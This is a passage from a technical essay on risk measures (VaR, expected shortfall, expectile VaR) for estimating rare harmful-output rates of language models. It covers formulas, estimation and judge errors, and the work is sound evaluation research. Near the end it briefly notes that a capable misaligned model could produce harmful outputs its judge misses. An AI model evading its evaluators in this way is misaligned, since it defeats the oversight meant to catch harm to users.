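ES is also a maximum over reweightings, but at 99% each case can have any weight from 0 to 100. The worst choice gives each failure a weight of 100, so the weighted mean is 0.8. Every reweighting allowed for expectile VaR at 0.99 is also allowed for ES at 99%, because the smallest weight is at most 1 and the largest is therefore at most 99. So ES is never lower than expectile VaR at the same level.

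Drapeau and Tadese give limits on how far apart expectile VaR and ES can be. At the 0.99 level, expectile VaR's excess over the mean is between about 49% and 99% of ES's excess. In the example, it is 55%.

Subadditivity follows directly from the dual representation. The worst reweighting for the sum of two losses applies the same weights to both. Each loss's own worst reweighting is at least as bad for that loss, so the two separate values add up to at least the value for the sum.

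The dual representation can also be read as a bound on the failure rate when deployment differs from testing. Suppose the kinds of cases stay the same, but some become more common relative to others, by a factor of at most 99. The model's failure rate could then rise from 0.8% to at most 44.4%. If the only restriction is that no case becomes more than 100 times as common as in testing, the limit is the ES, which is 80%. Neither limit covers failures that had no chance of occurring under the test distribution, because reweighting cannot increase a probability of zero.

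Delbaen also shows, as do Bellini and colleagues, that expectile VaR changes by at most k times the average change in the loss. If a judge mislabels one output in 1,000, expectile VaR at 0.99 is wrong by at most 0.099. The corresponding limit for ES at 99% is 0.1. Emmer and colleagues also list VaR as stable under such small changes, but this holds only if the quantile does not jump at the chosen level. For a failure indicator, VaR at 99% jumps from 0 to 1 when p rises even slightly above 1%.

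### Losses that move together

A subadditive measure never penalises diversification. Many risk managers also want a measure that shows no diversification benefit when there is no diversification. Two losses are comonotonic if both depend on one common factor and neither falls as that factor rises. A measure is comonotonically additive if the risk of the sum of two such losses always equals the sum of their separate risks. VaR and ES have this property, but expectile VaR does not, except at τ = 0.5.

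Suppose a product uses two models, and requests can be ranked by difficulty. The weaker model fails on the hardest 1% of requests, and the stronger model fails on the hardest 0.1%. Whenever the stronger model fails, the weaker one does too, so neither model compensates for the other's failures. At τ = 0.99, expectile VaR is 0.5 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger one, which add up to 0.59, but it is only 0.55 for the total number of failures. ES at 99% is 1 and 0.1 for the two models and 1.1 for the total, so it correctly shows no reduction in risk from diversification.

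The difference arises because the two models have different worst reweightings. The weaker model's worst reweighting gives extra weight to the hardest 1% of requests, while the stronger model's gives extra weight only to the hardest 0.1%. The worst reweighting for the total gives extra weight to the hardest 1%, so the stronger model contributes 0.05 instead of 0.09. For ES, the same reweighting is worst for both models, with a weight of 100 on the hardest 1% of requests.

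This is also why expectile VaR is not a weighted average of quantiles with fixed weights. Drapeau and Tadese show that an expectile is always a mixture of the mean and ES at some level, but the level and the proportions change with the loss. The mixture is 49% ES at the 99% level and 51% mean for the weaker model, and 9% ES at the 99.9% level and 91% mean for the stronger one.

Emmer and colleagues consider this a drawback of expectiles, because a firm using them may not notice that its risks are concentrated. The error is about 7% in the example, but it can be larger. If one model fails on the hardest 10% of requests and the other on the hardest 1%, expectile VaR at 0.99 is 1.05 for their combined loss, 26% less than 1.42, the sum of their separate figures. There is no error when one loss is a fixed multiple of the other, so two models that always fail together have an expectile VaR of 0.888,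 exactly twice the figure for one.

No adjustment can remove this weakness without losing another useful property. Emmer and colleagues show that a comonotonically additive version of expectile VaR would be a spectral risk measure, and Ziegel proved that the mean is the only elicitable spectral risk measure. A measure more cautious than the mean must therefore lack coherence, elicitability or comonotonic additivity. Delbaen identifies the smallest comonotonically additive measure that is never below a given expectile. It gives the correct value of 0.59 for the total in the first example, but it is not elicitable.

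Keeping additivity and elicitability leads back to quantiles. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) examines risk measures based on Choquet expected utility, a theory in which decision-makers may distort probabilities, and finds that only four kinds, including quantiles, meet the mixture condition. So VaR has its own theoretical justification, at least for people willing to give up subadditivity.

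### The debate over which measure to use

Emmer and colleagues also object that expectiles are less intuitive than VaR or ES, which seems right for most readers of a safety evaluation. "The average harm of the worst 1% of outputs" is easy to understand, while an expectile VaR of 0.444 is neither a frequency nor the average of a recognisable group of outputs. Supporters usually reply by pointing to the gain–loss ratio, which makes sense when money covers the losses. For language models, it is probably more useful to interpret the expectile as a worst case under reweighting, although this takes longer to explain.

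Another criticism of expectile VaR is that it depends on the whole distribution, but Fernandes and colleagues consider this an advantage because it lets an estimator use all the data. In their study of cryptocurrencies, prediction intervals at the 1% level were 11.4% to 50.9% wider for VaR than for expectiles, and 122.1% to 183.9% wider for ES. However, an expectile at 1% is much less strict than VaR or ES at the same level, at least for normally distributed losses, so some of its greater precision probably comes from measuring a part of the distribution that is easier to estimate.

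A failure indicator also has no natural choice of τ, since matching expectile VaR to VaR does not work there. The dual representation suggests setting k to the factor by which the riskiest requests could become more common in deployment, relative to the safest. A developer who thought a factor of 20 was plausible would use τ = 20/21, or about 0.952. This gives τ a meaning, though the factor would often be a guess.

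Emmer and colleagues concluded that ES "seems the best for use in practice" among the measures they compared. They did not find enough evidence to justify replacing it with expectiles in general, but thought expectiles were worth considering for specific applications. They also conceded that validating ES takes more data than validating VaR. Ziegel was more favourable to expectiles and called for further study of their potential as risk measures. A later proof that VaR and ES are jointly elicitable removed one of the main objections to ES, so the case for ES in banking, where regulators were already moving towards it, is probably stronger now than when Emmer and colleagues wrote.

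Emmer and colleagues' practical advice is harder to apply to language models. They suggest backtesting ES by approximating it as the average of four VaRs. For ES at 99%, these are the VaRs at 99%, 99.25%, 99.5% and 99.75%. If a model's failure probability is 0.8%, the approximation is 0.75, close to the true ES of 0.8. If the probability is 0.2%, all four VaRs are 0, while the true ES is 0.2. They also recommend inspecting the worst 0.25% of observations by hand. If a model fails less often than that, all its failures would be in the part that the statistical test leaves out.

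## Exact comparison on a binary failure indicator

VaR, ES and expectile VaR of a single failure indicator each reduce to a short, exact formula in the failure probability p. These formulas require no assumption about the shape of the tail.

### Deriving the formulas

Call the expectile VaR e. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, so is e, which means that failures are above it and successes are below it. A failure exceeds e by 1 − e and has probability p, so the average excess is p(1 − e). A success falls short by e and has probability 1 − p, so the average shortfall is (1 − p)e. With weight ratio k, the balance equation is

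k × p(1 − e) = (1 − p)e

Collecting the terms in e gives kp = (1 − p + kp)e, so

expectile VaR = kp / (1 + (k − 1)p)

The formula above is equivalent to the one in Drapeau and Tadese (2019), *Dual Representation of Expectile Based Expected Shortfall and Its Properties*, which gives the expectile of a yes/no loss as (1 − a)p / ((1 − 2a)p + a), where a = 1 − τ. Dividing the numerator and denominator by a produces the formula above, because (1 − a)/a = k and (1 − 2a)/a = k − 1.

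Delbaen also gives a formula, but it seems to contain a misprint. Converted to a loss, it is kp / (k − (k − 1)p), which equals k when p is 1. With k = 99, a loss that can never exceed 1 would have a risk of 99. Delbaen's method of proof leads to the denominator 1 + (k − 1)p instead. The difference matters for rare failures. At p = 0.001 and k = 99, the printed formula gives 0.001 and the corrected one gives 0.090.

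For VaR, the chance that the loss is 0 is 1 − p. If this is at least α, then 0 is the smallest loss that meets the definition, and otherwise the smallest is 1:

VaR(α) = 0 if p ≤ 1 − α, and 1 if p > 1 − α

ES is the average of VaR over all levels u from α to 1. VaR at level u is 1 only when u is above 1 − p. If p is below 1 − α, these levels cover a length of p out of a total length of 1 − α, so the average is p/(1 − α). If p is higher, VaR is 1 at every level in the range and the average is 1. So

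ES(α) = the smaller of p/(1 − α) and 1

Kania (2026), in *Coherent Risk from Finite Models*, uses the same expression for a loss of size one.

Some papers define tail averages differently, and their definitions give very different answers for yes/no losses. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms from language models, defines CVaR as the average of the losses that are at least as large as VaR. This causes little trouble for its graded risk scores if few prompts share the same score. For a rare failure, however, VaR is 0 and every loss is at least 0, so the average covers all outputs and equals p. Drapeau and Tadese define a "tail conditional expectation" as the average of the losses strictly above VaR. For a rare failure, that average includes only the failures, so it is 1 however small p is. The next table compares the three calculations for p = 0.001 at a level of 99%.

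| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of VaR over all levels above 99% (ES) | 0.1 |
| Average of losses at or above VaR | 0.001 |
| Average of losses strictly above VaR | 1 |

Drapeau and Tadese also state that ES is never lower than the tail conditional expectation. This is true if the tail conditional expectation is the average of losses at or above VaR, but it can be false if only losses strictly above VaR are averaged. For a rare failure, that average is 1, while ES is 0.1.

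### How the measures change with the failure probability

At a level of 0.99, where k is 99, the formulas give the following values.

| Failure probability p | VaR | ES | Expectile VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.839 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

VaR is the same for a model that fails once in 100,000 outputs as for one that fails once in 100. It depends only on whether the failure probability p is above 1%, so it is almost useless for measuring rare failures.

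ES equals 100p for failure rates p up to 1%, so in that range it adds no information beyond the failure rate itself. At higher failure rates ES is always 1, so a model that fails on 5% of outputs has the same ES as one that fails on half of them.

Expectile VaR keeps rising until p is 1. For very rare failures it is close to 99p, because the denominator is close to 1. Its slope, k / (1 + (k − 1)p)², falls from 99 at p = 0 to 1/99 at p = 1. Reducing the failure rate from 5% to 2% would lower expectile VaR from 0.839 to 0.669, but VaR and ES would both stay at 1.

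ES and expectile VaR differ little when failures are very rare. For p up to 1 − τ, the ratio of ES to expectile VaR at the same level is (1 + (k − 1)p)/τ. At a level of 0.99, this ratio is 1.02 when p is one in 10,000. It reaches its maximum of exactly 2 when p is 1%, then falls towards 1 as p increases further.

The steep slope near zero makes both measures sensitive to a judge's mistakes. If a model never fails but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its outputs as failures, its measured expectile VaR at 0.99 is 0.5 and its ES is 1. Kania proves that this is also the worst case for graded harm scores between 0 and 1. For any law-invariant coherent risk measure, changing the scores of a share t of outputs can move the measure by at most its value for a failure indicator with p = t. For expectile VaR, this limit is 0.5 here, much tighter than the limit of 0.99 given by k times the average change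 in the loss.

The curve's shape can also mislead an evaluator who averages results across topics. Suppose half the prompts are about medicine and half about law. One model fails on 2% of the medical prompts and none of the legal ones, while another fails on 1% of each. Both have an overall p of 1% and an expectile VaR of 0.5. But if the evaluator averages the expectile VaRs of the two topics, the result is 0.33 for the model with concentrated failures and 0.5 for the other. ES has the same problem, with averages of 0.5 and 1. The evaluator should calculate the overall p before applying the formula.

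### How the measures change with the level

The next table keeps p at 0.001 and changes the level. For expectile VaR, the level is τ.

| Level | Weight ratio k | VaR | ES | Expectile VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0089 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 1 | 1 | 0.909 |

The same model can have an expectile VaR of 0.001 or 0.909 depending on τ, so a reported value cannot be interpreted without knowing τ. For example, an expectile VaR of 0.09 corresponds to a failure rate of 0.1% if τ is 0.99 and about 1.1% if τ is 0.9.

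Expectile VaR is 0.5 when τ equals 1 − p. An evaluator interested mainly in failure rates around one in 1,000 could therefore choose τ = 0.999, which puts those rates in the middle of the scale. That would make the results easier to read, but it isn't evidence that k should be 999.

### Multiplying the odds of failure

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability of failure divided by the probability of success. Dividing both sides of the balance equation by (1 − p)(1 − e) gives

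e / (1 − e) = k × p / (1 − p)

Expectile VaR is the probability we get by multiplying the odds of failure by k. If p is 0.001, the odds are 1 to 999. When k is 99, multiplying by k gives odds of 99 to 999, which is a probability of 99/1,098, or 0.090.

The adjustment multiplies every model's odds of failure by the same factor k, so the ratio between two models' odds is the same at every τ. But the ratio between their expectile VaRs changes with τ. For failure rates of 2% and 1%, it is 1.34 at τ = 0.99 and 1.86 at τ = 0.9.

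The same formula appears in the study of imprecise probability, which represents doubt about a probability by a set of alternatives to it. *A Unifying Frame for Neighbourhood and Distortion Models* (Miranda, Montes and Destercke, 2019) compares several ways of building such a set around a starting probability. One of these, the "constant odds ratio" model, has a distortion parameter δ between 0 and 1. When 1 − δ = 1/k, the highest probability of failure in the set equals the expectile VaR. The paper's general equation for this model is the balance equation written for gains instead of losses.

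ES corresponds to another of these models, the pari-mutuel model. According to *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019), this model comes from horse betting, where a bookmaker sells a bet for more than its fair price. The model replaces a probability p with the smaller of (1 + δ)p and 1. When 1 + δ equals 1/(1 − α), the result is the ES of a failure indicator.

Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket that pays £1,000 if a model's next output is a failure, and the probability of failure, p, is 0.001. The fair price is £1. The price would be £100 under ES at 99% and about £90 under expectile VaR at 0.99. If p were 0.05, the price under ES would be £1,000, so the buyer could never make a profit. Under expectile VaR it would be £839.

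### Expectile value-at-risk as a stress test

Expectile VaR is also the failure rate that would result if failing cases became k times as common relative to the rest. A million outputs with p = 0.001 contain 1,000 failures and 999,000 successes. If failing cases became 99 times as common relative to successful ones, there would be 99,000 failures for every 999,000 successes. The failure rate would be 99,000/1,098,000, or 9.0%. In general it would be

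kp / (kp + 1 − p)

which is the formula for expectile VaR. This is the worst case over reweightings again, with the failures getting k times the weight of the successes.

The equivalent stress test for ES at 99% multiplies the share of failing cases in all traffic by 100, from 0.1% to 10%. When p is above 1%, the multiplied share would exceed 100%, so ES is capped at 1. Multiplying the ratio of failures to successes keeps the share below 100%, because some successes always remain.

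How realistic the stress test is depends on what could change in deployment, where users choose the prompts but not the outputs. If a model fails at the same rate on every prompt, no change in the mix of prompts can raise its failure rate, and the stress test is too pessimistic. The test is more realistic if the failures come from a small group of prompts on which the model nearly always fails, since those prompts could become more common.

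The stress test can also be too optimistic, since no reweighting covers failures that could not occur in testing. Miranda and colleagues include a model that allows for such failures, the linear-vacuous mixture, which assumes that a share δ of cases could come from an unknown source. The worst-case failure rate is then (1 − δ)p + δ. If 1% of traffic could be of a new kind, this rate is at least 1%, however well the language model did in testing. They suggest that the mixture is the best of their models overall, though they add that this depends on which properties matter. Because users of language models often find new kinds of prompts, it is worth considering alongside or instead of expectile VaR.

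### The objection that only the failure probability matters

The main objection to using expectile VaR here is that it adds no information about the model beyond its failure rate p. It strictly increases with p, so it ranks models in the same order as their failure rates. VaR and ES also depend only on p, but they rank models less finely because many values of p give the same result.

Any other law-invariant risk measure has the same limitation. *An axiomatic approach to default risk and model uncertainty in rating systems* (2023) studies risk measures for a borrower's default, which is also a yes/no event, and treats the law-invariant measures as functions of the default probability. It also examines when such a function never decreases, since a measure that fell as default became more likely could give a risky borrower a safe rating.

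Drapeau and Tadese study "expectile-based expected shortfall", which averages expectile VaR over all levels above τ. This more elaborate measure would not help, because it also increases with p and so ranks models in the same order. At τ = 0.99, it is 0.239 for p = 0.001, compared with 0.1 for ordinary ES, and 0.915 for p = 0.05, compared with 1 for ordinary ES.

A limit on expectile VaR is therefore a limit on p. If the limit is c, solving the formula for p gives

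p ≤ c / (k − (k − 1)c)

With τ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.01, p can be at most 0.01/98.02, or about 0.000102. The table gives the highest permitted failure probability for other choices.

| Limit on expectile VaR | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 | τ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00112 | 0.000102 | 0.0000101 |
| 0.1 | 0.0122 | 0.00112 | 0.000111 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A limit of 0.01 at τ = 0.9 permits the same failure rate as a limit of 0.1 at τ = 0.99. A developer could therefore make a rule sound stricter by choosing a high τ or a low limit without changing what it allows. Stating the limit on p directly would avoid this.

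Some research on language models already uses the failure probability p. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of harmful outputs, despite the phrase "tail risks" in its title. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, defines hallucination risk as the average of a 0/1 indicator, which is also the failure probability.

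One reply to the objection is that an evaluator can use k to express how averse they are to failures, but they don't need expectile VaR to do this. An evaluator who thinks one failure is as bad as 99 successes are good could require p to be below 1%. This is equivalent to requiring an expectile VaR below 0.5 at τ = 0.99, but easier to understand.

A better reply is that k can account for differences between testing and deployment. Gumaan notes that a model may hallucinate more on inputs unlike its training data, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) includes the input distribution in its definition of a model's tail behavior. Multiplying the odds of failure by k is a simple way to allow for a different distribution.

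Research on forecasting offers some support for such an adjustment. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) argues that errors in a forecasting model often lead to underestimates of the chance of rare events. It proposes that forecasters quote odds that include a margin for this error, based on how certain they are of the model. Expectile VaR leaves a similar margin. However, the argument does not show that the correction should be the same factor for every p, or how large that factor should be.

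A developer could estimate k from earlier releases. Suppose a model failed on 0.1% of outputs in testing and 1% in deployment. The odds of failure rose from 0.001001 to 0.010101, so k is about 10.1 and τ is about 0.91. If k were similar across several releases, the developer could reasonably use it to predict the next release's failure rate in deployment. Later data could confirm or contradict that forecast, unlike a figure based on τ = 0.99 only because 99% is a familiar level.

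The allowance can change the ranking of two models only if they have different values of k. Suppose one model fails on 0.1% of test outputs, but its users are so different from the testers that k should be 99. Another fails on 0.5%, but k should be 9 for its setting. Their expectile VaRs are 0.090 and 0.043, so the model with the higher test failure rate appears safer. This may be the right conclusion, but it comes from the evaluator's judgement about deployment, not from the risk measure. Publishing p and k separately would let readers check that judgement or replace it with their own.

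### Elicitability on yes/no losses

Expectile VaR's main theoretical advantage over ES is that it is elicitable on its own. For a failure indicator y, its usual score for a forecast x becomes

τ(1 − x)² for a failure, and (1 − τ)x² for a success

With equal weights, this is half the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. Expectile VaR therefore minimises a weighted Brier score that penalises the same size of error k times as heavily when a failure occurs. Its expected value is

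τp(1 − x)² + (1 − τ)(1 − p)x²

Setting the slope to zero gives x = τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)), which equals kp / (1 + (k − 1)p).

With p = 0.001 and τ = 0.99, the expectile VaR is 0.0902, and a forecast of that value has an expected penalty of 0.000901. A forecast of 0.001, the actual failure rate, has a higher expected penalty of 0.000988, and a forecast of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.002745.

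The weighted Brier score is one of many scores that work. The solution above is the average weight on failures divided by the average weight on all outputs. Brehmer presents a theorem that gives a family of scoring rules for such ratios, one for each strictly convex function. Applying the theorem with x² gives the weighted Brier score, apart from a term that does not depend on the forecast. Applying it with x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) gives a weighted logarithmic score, which is −τ ln x for a failure and −(1 − τ) ln(1 − x) for a success.

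ES turns out to be elicitable for failure indicators too. This is a derivation from the definitions, not a published result about language models. Consider the score

(y/(1 − α) − x)², with x between 0 and 1

The average of y/(1 − α) is p/(1 − α), so the expected score is a constant plus (p/(1 − α) − x)², which is smallest when x is as close as possible to p/(1 − α). The best permitted forecast is therefore p/(1 − α) if that is at most 1, and 1 otherwise. This forecast is unique and equals ES. As Brehmer points out, any quantity defined as the unique minimiser of an expected score is elicitable.

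At a level of 99%, the score is (100 − x)² for a failure and x² for a success. With p = 0.001, the average score is lowest at x = 0.1. With p = 0.05, it would be lowest at x = 5, but x is restricted to at most 1, so the best forecast is 1.

This is consistent with the proof that ES is not elicitable in general, because Brehmer defines elicitability relative to a class of distributions and the general proof requires a class with more varied losses. If two sources of failure indicators have the same ES below 1, they have the same p, so any mixture of them has that p and ES too. If both have an ES of 1, both have a p of at least 1 − α, and any mixture does too, which makes its ES 1. The counterexamples that rule out elicitability for graded losses therefore cannot arise.

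The score for ES is also a rescaled Brier score. Each ES forecast x implies a failure probability of (1 − α)x, and the score is the squared error of that probability, divided by (1 − α)². It therefore ranks ES forecasts in the same order as the Brier score ranks the implied forecasts of p, which cannot exceed 1 − α.

VaR is elicitable for failure indicators except at p = 1 − α. A suitable score must favour a forecast of 1 when p is above 1 − α, and a forecast of 0 when p is at or below it. But the difference between the two expected scores changes continuously with p, so at exactly 1 − α the score cannot strictly favour 0. This is a minor flaw compared with how little VaR shows about rare failures.

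Expectile VaR has its special advantage over ES only when the loss can take more than two values, so the advantage disappears for a single yes/no loss. The example of two sources with harm scores of 0, 1 and 2, which showed that ES is not elicitable, would also apply if the scores were the number of failures from two models.

The weighted score still penalises errors differently from the ordinary Brier score. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, one forecaster predicts 0.01% and another predicts 0.2%. The ordinary Brier score gives a lower expected penalty to the forecast of 0.01%, because it is closer to the true rate. Converted to expectile VaR at 0.99, the forecasts become 0.0098 and 0.166, while the true value is 0.090, so the weighted score gives a lower expected penalty to the forecast of 0.2%. This ranking is probably better for safety, since underestimating the failure rate by a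 factor of ten is more dangerous than overestimating it by a factor of two. But an evaluator can get the same ranking without expectile VaR by applying the logarithmic score to the forecasts of p. Compared with forecasting the true rate, the expected logarithmic penalty is higher by about 0.0014 for the forecast of 0.01% and 0.0003 for the forecast of 0.2%.

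## Estimating the measure when failures are rare

An evaluator has to estimate a language model's failure probability from a sample of judged outputs. This probability is the only unknown in the formula for expectile VaR, since the choice of τ fixes everything else.

### The plug-in estimate and its interval

Suppose a judge finds K failures among n outputs, each from a fresh prompt. The usual estimate of p is K/n. Putting it into the formula kp / (1 + (k − 1)p) gives what statisticians call the plug-in estimate:

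estimated expectile VaR = kK / (n + (k − 1)K)

With 10 failures in 10,000 outputs and τ = 0.99, the estimate is 990/10,980, or 0.090.

The Clopper–Pearson interval shows how far off this estimate could be. It uses exact binomial probabilities, so it stays valid when failures are few. Its lower end is the value of p at which 10 or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which 10 or fewer failures would have that same probability. Here the interval for p runs from 0.00048 to 0.00184. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses the same example but gives the upper end as 0.00018, which is presumably a misprint because it is lower than the estimate.

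Expectile VaR always increases with p, so the evaluator can transform both ends of the interval as it did the estimate. The resulting interval runs from 0.045 to 0.154. It contains the true expectile VaR exactly when the original interval contains the true p, so it has the same coverage of at least 95%. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors is less reliable at such low counts. With one failure in 10,000 outputs, it would put the lower end below zero.

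The transformation does not make the estimate more precise. For small p, the standard error of K/n is about √(p/n). Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million requires about ten million samples. By the same formula, a relative error of 10% at p = 0.0001 requires about a million samples, which would contain about 100 failures. With exactly 100 failures, the interval would be 0.000081 to 0.000122 for p and 0.0080 to 0.0119 for expectile VaR at 0.99.

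The relative error of expectile VaR is approximately the relative error of p divided by 1 + (k − 1)p. This turns a 10% error into 9.9% at p = 0.01%, and into 5% at p = 1%. The error shrinks because the formula maps the same range of failure rates to a proportionally narrower range of values. The estimate of p is no more precise, since converting the interval back into failure rates gives the original interval.

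### Bias in small samples

The plug-in estimate is too low on average. This is an example of Jensen's inequality: expectile VaR flattens as p rises, so one failure too many raises the estimate by less than one failure too few lowers it. With 1,000 outputs and p = 0.001, the expected number of failures is one, which would give the correct value of 0.090. No failures would give 0, and two would give 0.166. Averaged over all possible counts, the estimate is 0.083.

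Kania uses the same inequality to show that the bias is never positive for the mean, ES, the worst possible loss and two kinds of spectral risk measure. He calculates the errors exactly for a yes/no loss with p = 0.005 and samples of 32 to 2,048, but he does not cover VaR or expectile VaR. The table shows his results for ES at 97.5%, whose true value is 0.2. The last two columns, which are not from his paper, apply the same binomial formula to expectile VaR at τ = 0.975, whose true value is 0.164. "Typical error" means root-mean-square error.

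| Outputs | Chance of no failures | ES, bias | ES, typical error | Expectile VaR, bias | Expectile VaR, typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 85% | −0.052 | 0.359 | −0.079 | 0.218 |
| 128 | 53% | −0.001 | 0.245 | −0.030 | 0.155 |
| 512 | 8% | about 0 | 0.125 | −0.008 | 0.084 |
| 2,048 | under 0.01% | about 0 | 0.062 | −0.002 | 0.043 |

The bias of ES disappears quickly as the sample grows, because the estimate is 40 times the observed failure rate until that rate reaches 2.5%, and a linear function of the observed rate adds no bias. With 32 outputs, a single failure is already a rate of 3.1%, so the estimate is either 0 or 1. Expectile VaR is nonlinear at every failure rate, so its bias only halves when the sample size doubles.

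Kania points out that an ES estimate can have little bias and still be inaccurate. With 512 outputs, ES has almost no bias, but its typical error is more than half its true value. He also warns against ranking the measures by absolute error, because their true values differ. With 2,048 outputs, the typical error is 31% of the true value for ES and 26% for expectile VaR. Most of this difference comes from the squeezing described above, so it is not a reason to prefer expectile VaR.

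The VaR estimate can instead be too high. The true VaR here is 0, but 15% of samples of 32 outputs would contain at least one failure, and each of those samples would give an estimate of 1.

### When no output fails

For a well-trained model, the most likely result of a small test is no failures at all. The plug-in estimate of expectile VaR is then 0 for every τ, which is true only if the model never fails. An upper bound is more useful. If 1,000 outputs are all clean, the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

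(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is about 0.003. At τ = 0.99, this gives an upper bound of 0.23 on expectile VaR, compared with 0.30 on ES at 99%. The point estimate of expectile VaR from the same 1,000 outputs is 0.

The calculation can be reversed to find how many clean outputs an evaluator needs before claiming, with 95% confidence, that expectile VaR is within a limit. At τ = 0.99, a limit of 0.5 requires about 300 clean outputs, a limit of 0.1 about 2,700 and a limit of 0.01 about 29,400. To expect to pass such a test, a developer needs a model well inside the limit. If the true failure rate were half the rate that corresponds to a limit of 0.01, the model would produce 29,400 clean outputs in a row only 22% of the time.

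Kania proves a lower limit on the error of any estimator of a law-invariant coherent risk measure, so a better estimator would not solve the problem. For expectile VaR at 0.99 and 1,000 outputs, his formula implies that every estimator has at least a 27% chance of being wrong by more than 0.045 for some distribution of losses. To see why, compare a model that never fails with one that fails with probability p = 0.001. The second produces 1,000 clean outputs 37% of the time, and the two models can't be told apart from those outputs. Their true values are 0.090 apart, so any estimate from those outputs is wrong by at least 0.045 for one of them.

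These bounds also assume that the outputs are independent draws from the prompt distribution. If the 1,000 clean outputs were ten samples for each of 100 prompts, and the model either always or never failed on a given prompt, nine of the ten samples would add no information about p. Counting one output per prompt raises the upper bound on p to 0.03 and the upper bound on expectile VaR from 0.23 to 0.75.

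### What judge errors do to the estimate

All of this treats the judge as perfect. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly flags a share f of the acceptable outputs and misses a share m of the real failures. The measured failure rate is then

q = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

If the true failure rate p is 0.0001 and the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a miss rate of 10%, the measured failure rate is 0.00109. The expectile VaR at 0.99 computed from this measured rate is 0.097, while the true value is 0.0098. About 92% of the flagged outputs are acceptable, so the estimate is determined mostly by the judge's false positives.

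The transformation multiplies the absolute error by about 89, from 0.001 to 0.088. It slightly reduces the relative error, since the measured failure rate is 10.9 times too high and expectile VaR is 9.9 times too high. A larger sample would not help, because the interval would narrow around the wrong value.

When failures are this rare, false positives distort the estimate much more than misses do. If the judge produced no false positives but still missed 10% of the failures, the reported value would be 0.0088, which is close to the true value.

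An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the estimate by solving for p:

p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)

However, this correction is sensitive to small errors in f. If the evaluator believes f is 0.001 but it is really 0.0011, the corrected estimate of p is 0.00021, more than twice the true value. If f is really 0.0009, the corrected estimate is negative. Even measuring f with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 100,000 outputs known to be acceptable.

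Checking the flagged outputs again is usually more practical. In a million outputs, the judge would flag about 1,090, few enough for people to read, and about 90 of these would be real failures. Rechecking removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the judge missed. Such misses could be a larger problem for some models because, as *Estimating Tail Risks* notes, a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that its judge fails to detect.

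### Sampling where failures are more common

A million samples is a lot for one estimate, so several groups have looked for methods that need fewer. In early work from 2024, as Jones and colleagues describe it, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model that always chooses the most likely token would produce one specific token on prompts drawn from a synthetic distribution. Later methods handle whole responses, which a harm judge needs.

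Kim and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on school maths problems with variable numbers, and found that a small set of input values accounted for most of the failures. On one problem template, about 82% of Gemini's failures came from particular values, such as those that required it to multiply 35 by 43. By sampling such inputs more often, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than with uniform sampling. The method works well when the inputs have a few known parameters, but ordinary user prompts lack these, and harmful answers are much harder to judge than wrong arithmetic.

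*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* concentrates on the outputs, using importance sampling. For each query, the method samples from a modified copy of the model that fails more often, and then corrects for the modification:

estimate = (1/n) × the sum, over the failing outputs, of P(output from original) / P(output from modified copy)

Suppose the original model fails on one output in 10,000 and the copy on one in ten, and the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce each failing output. Each failure from the copy then counts as 1/1,000. A sample of 500 outputs from the copy would contain about 50 failures, which count as 0.05 in total. Dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. Plain sampling of 500 outputs from the original would probably find no failures.

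The copy is the same model with its internal activations shifted, a technique called steering, which is used here only to generate samples. Stronger steering produces more failures, but it also produces outputs that the original model would almost never write. The corrections then vary so much that the estimate becomes unreliable. To limit this, the method can blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. It chooses the settings automatically using a subset of the queries.

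The study tested five models of modest size, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, on 313 harmful queries without jailbreaks. Its estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples per query, but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also measured sycophancy and hallucination on two of the models, with 20 queries for each, and the advantage over plain sampling was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

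Its plain samples also show that checking one output per query can miss most of the queries a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the queries, but after 10,000 samples per query, the model had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators cannot use it on most commercial models. The study checked the method's accuracy against 10,000 plain samples, which give little information about rates much below one in 10,000, and the comparison leaves out queries for which plain sampling found no failures. Some of the study's estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and the study does not confirm them. As with any importance sampling, the estimate will usually be too low if the steered copy rarely produces some kind of failure that the original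 produces, and the sample may show no sign of the error.

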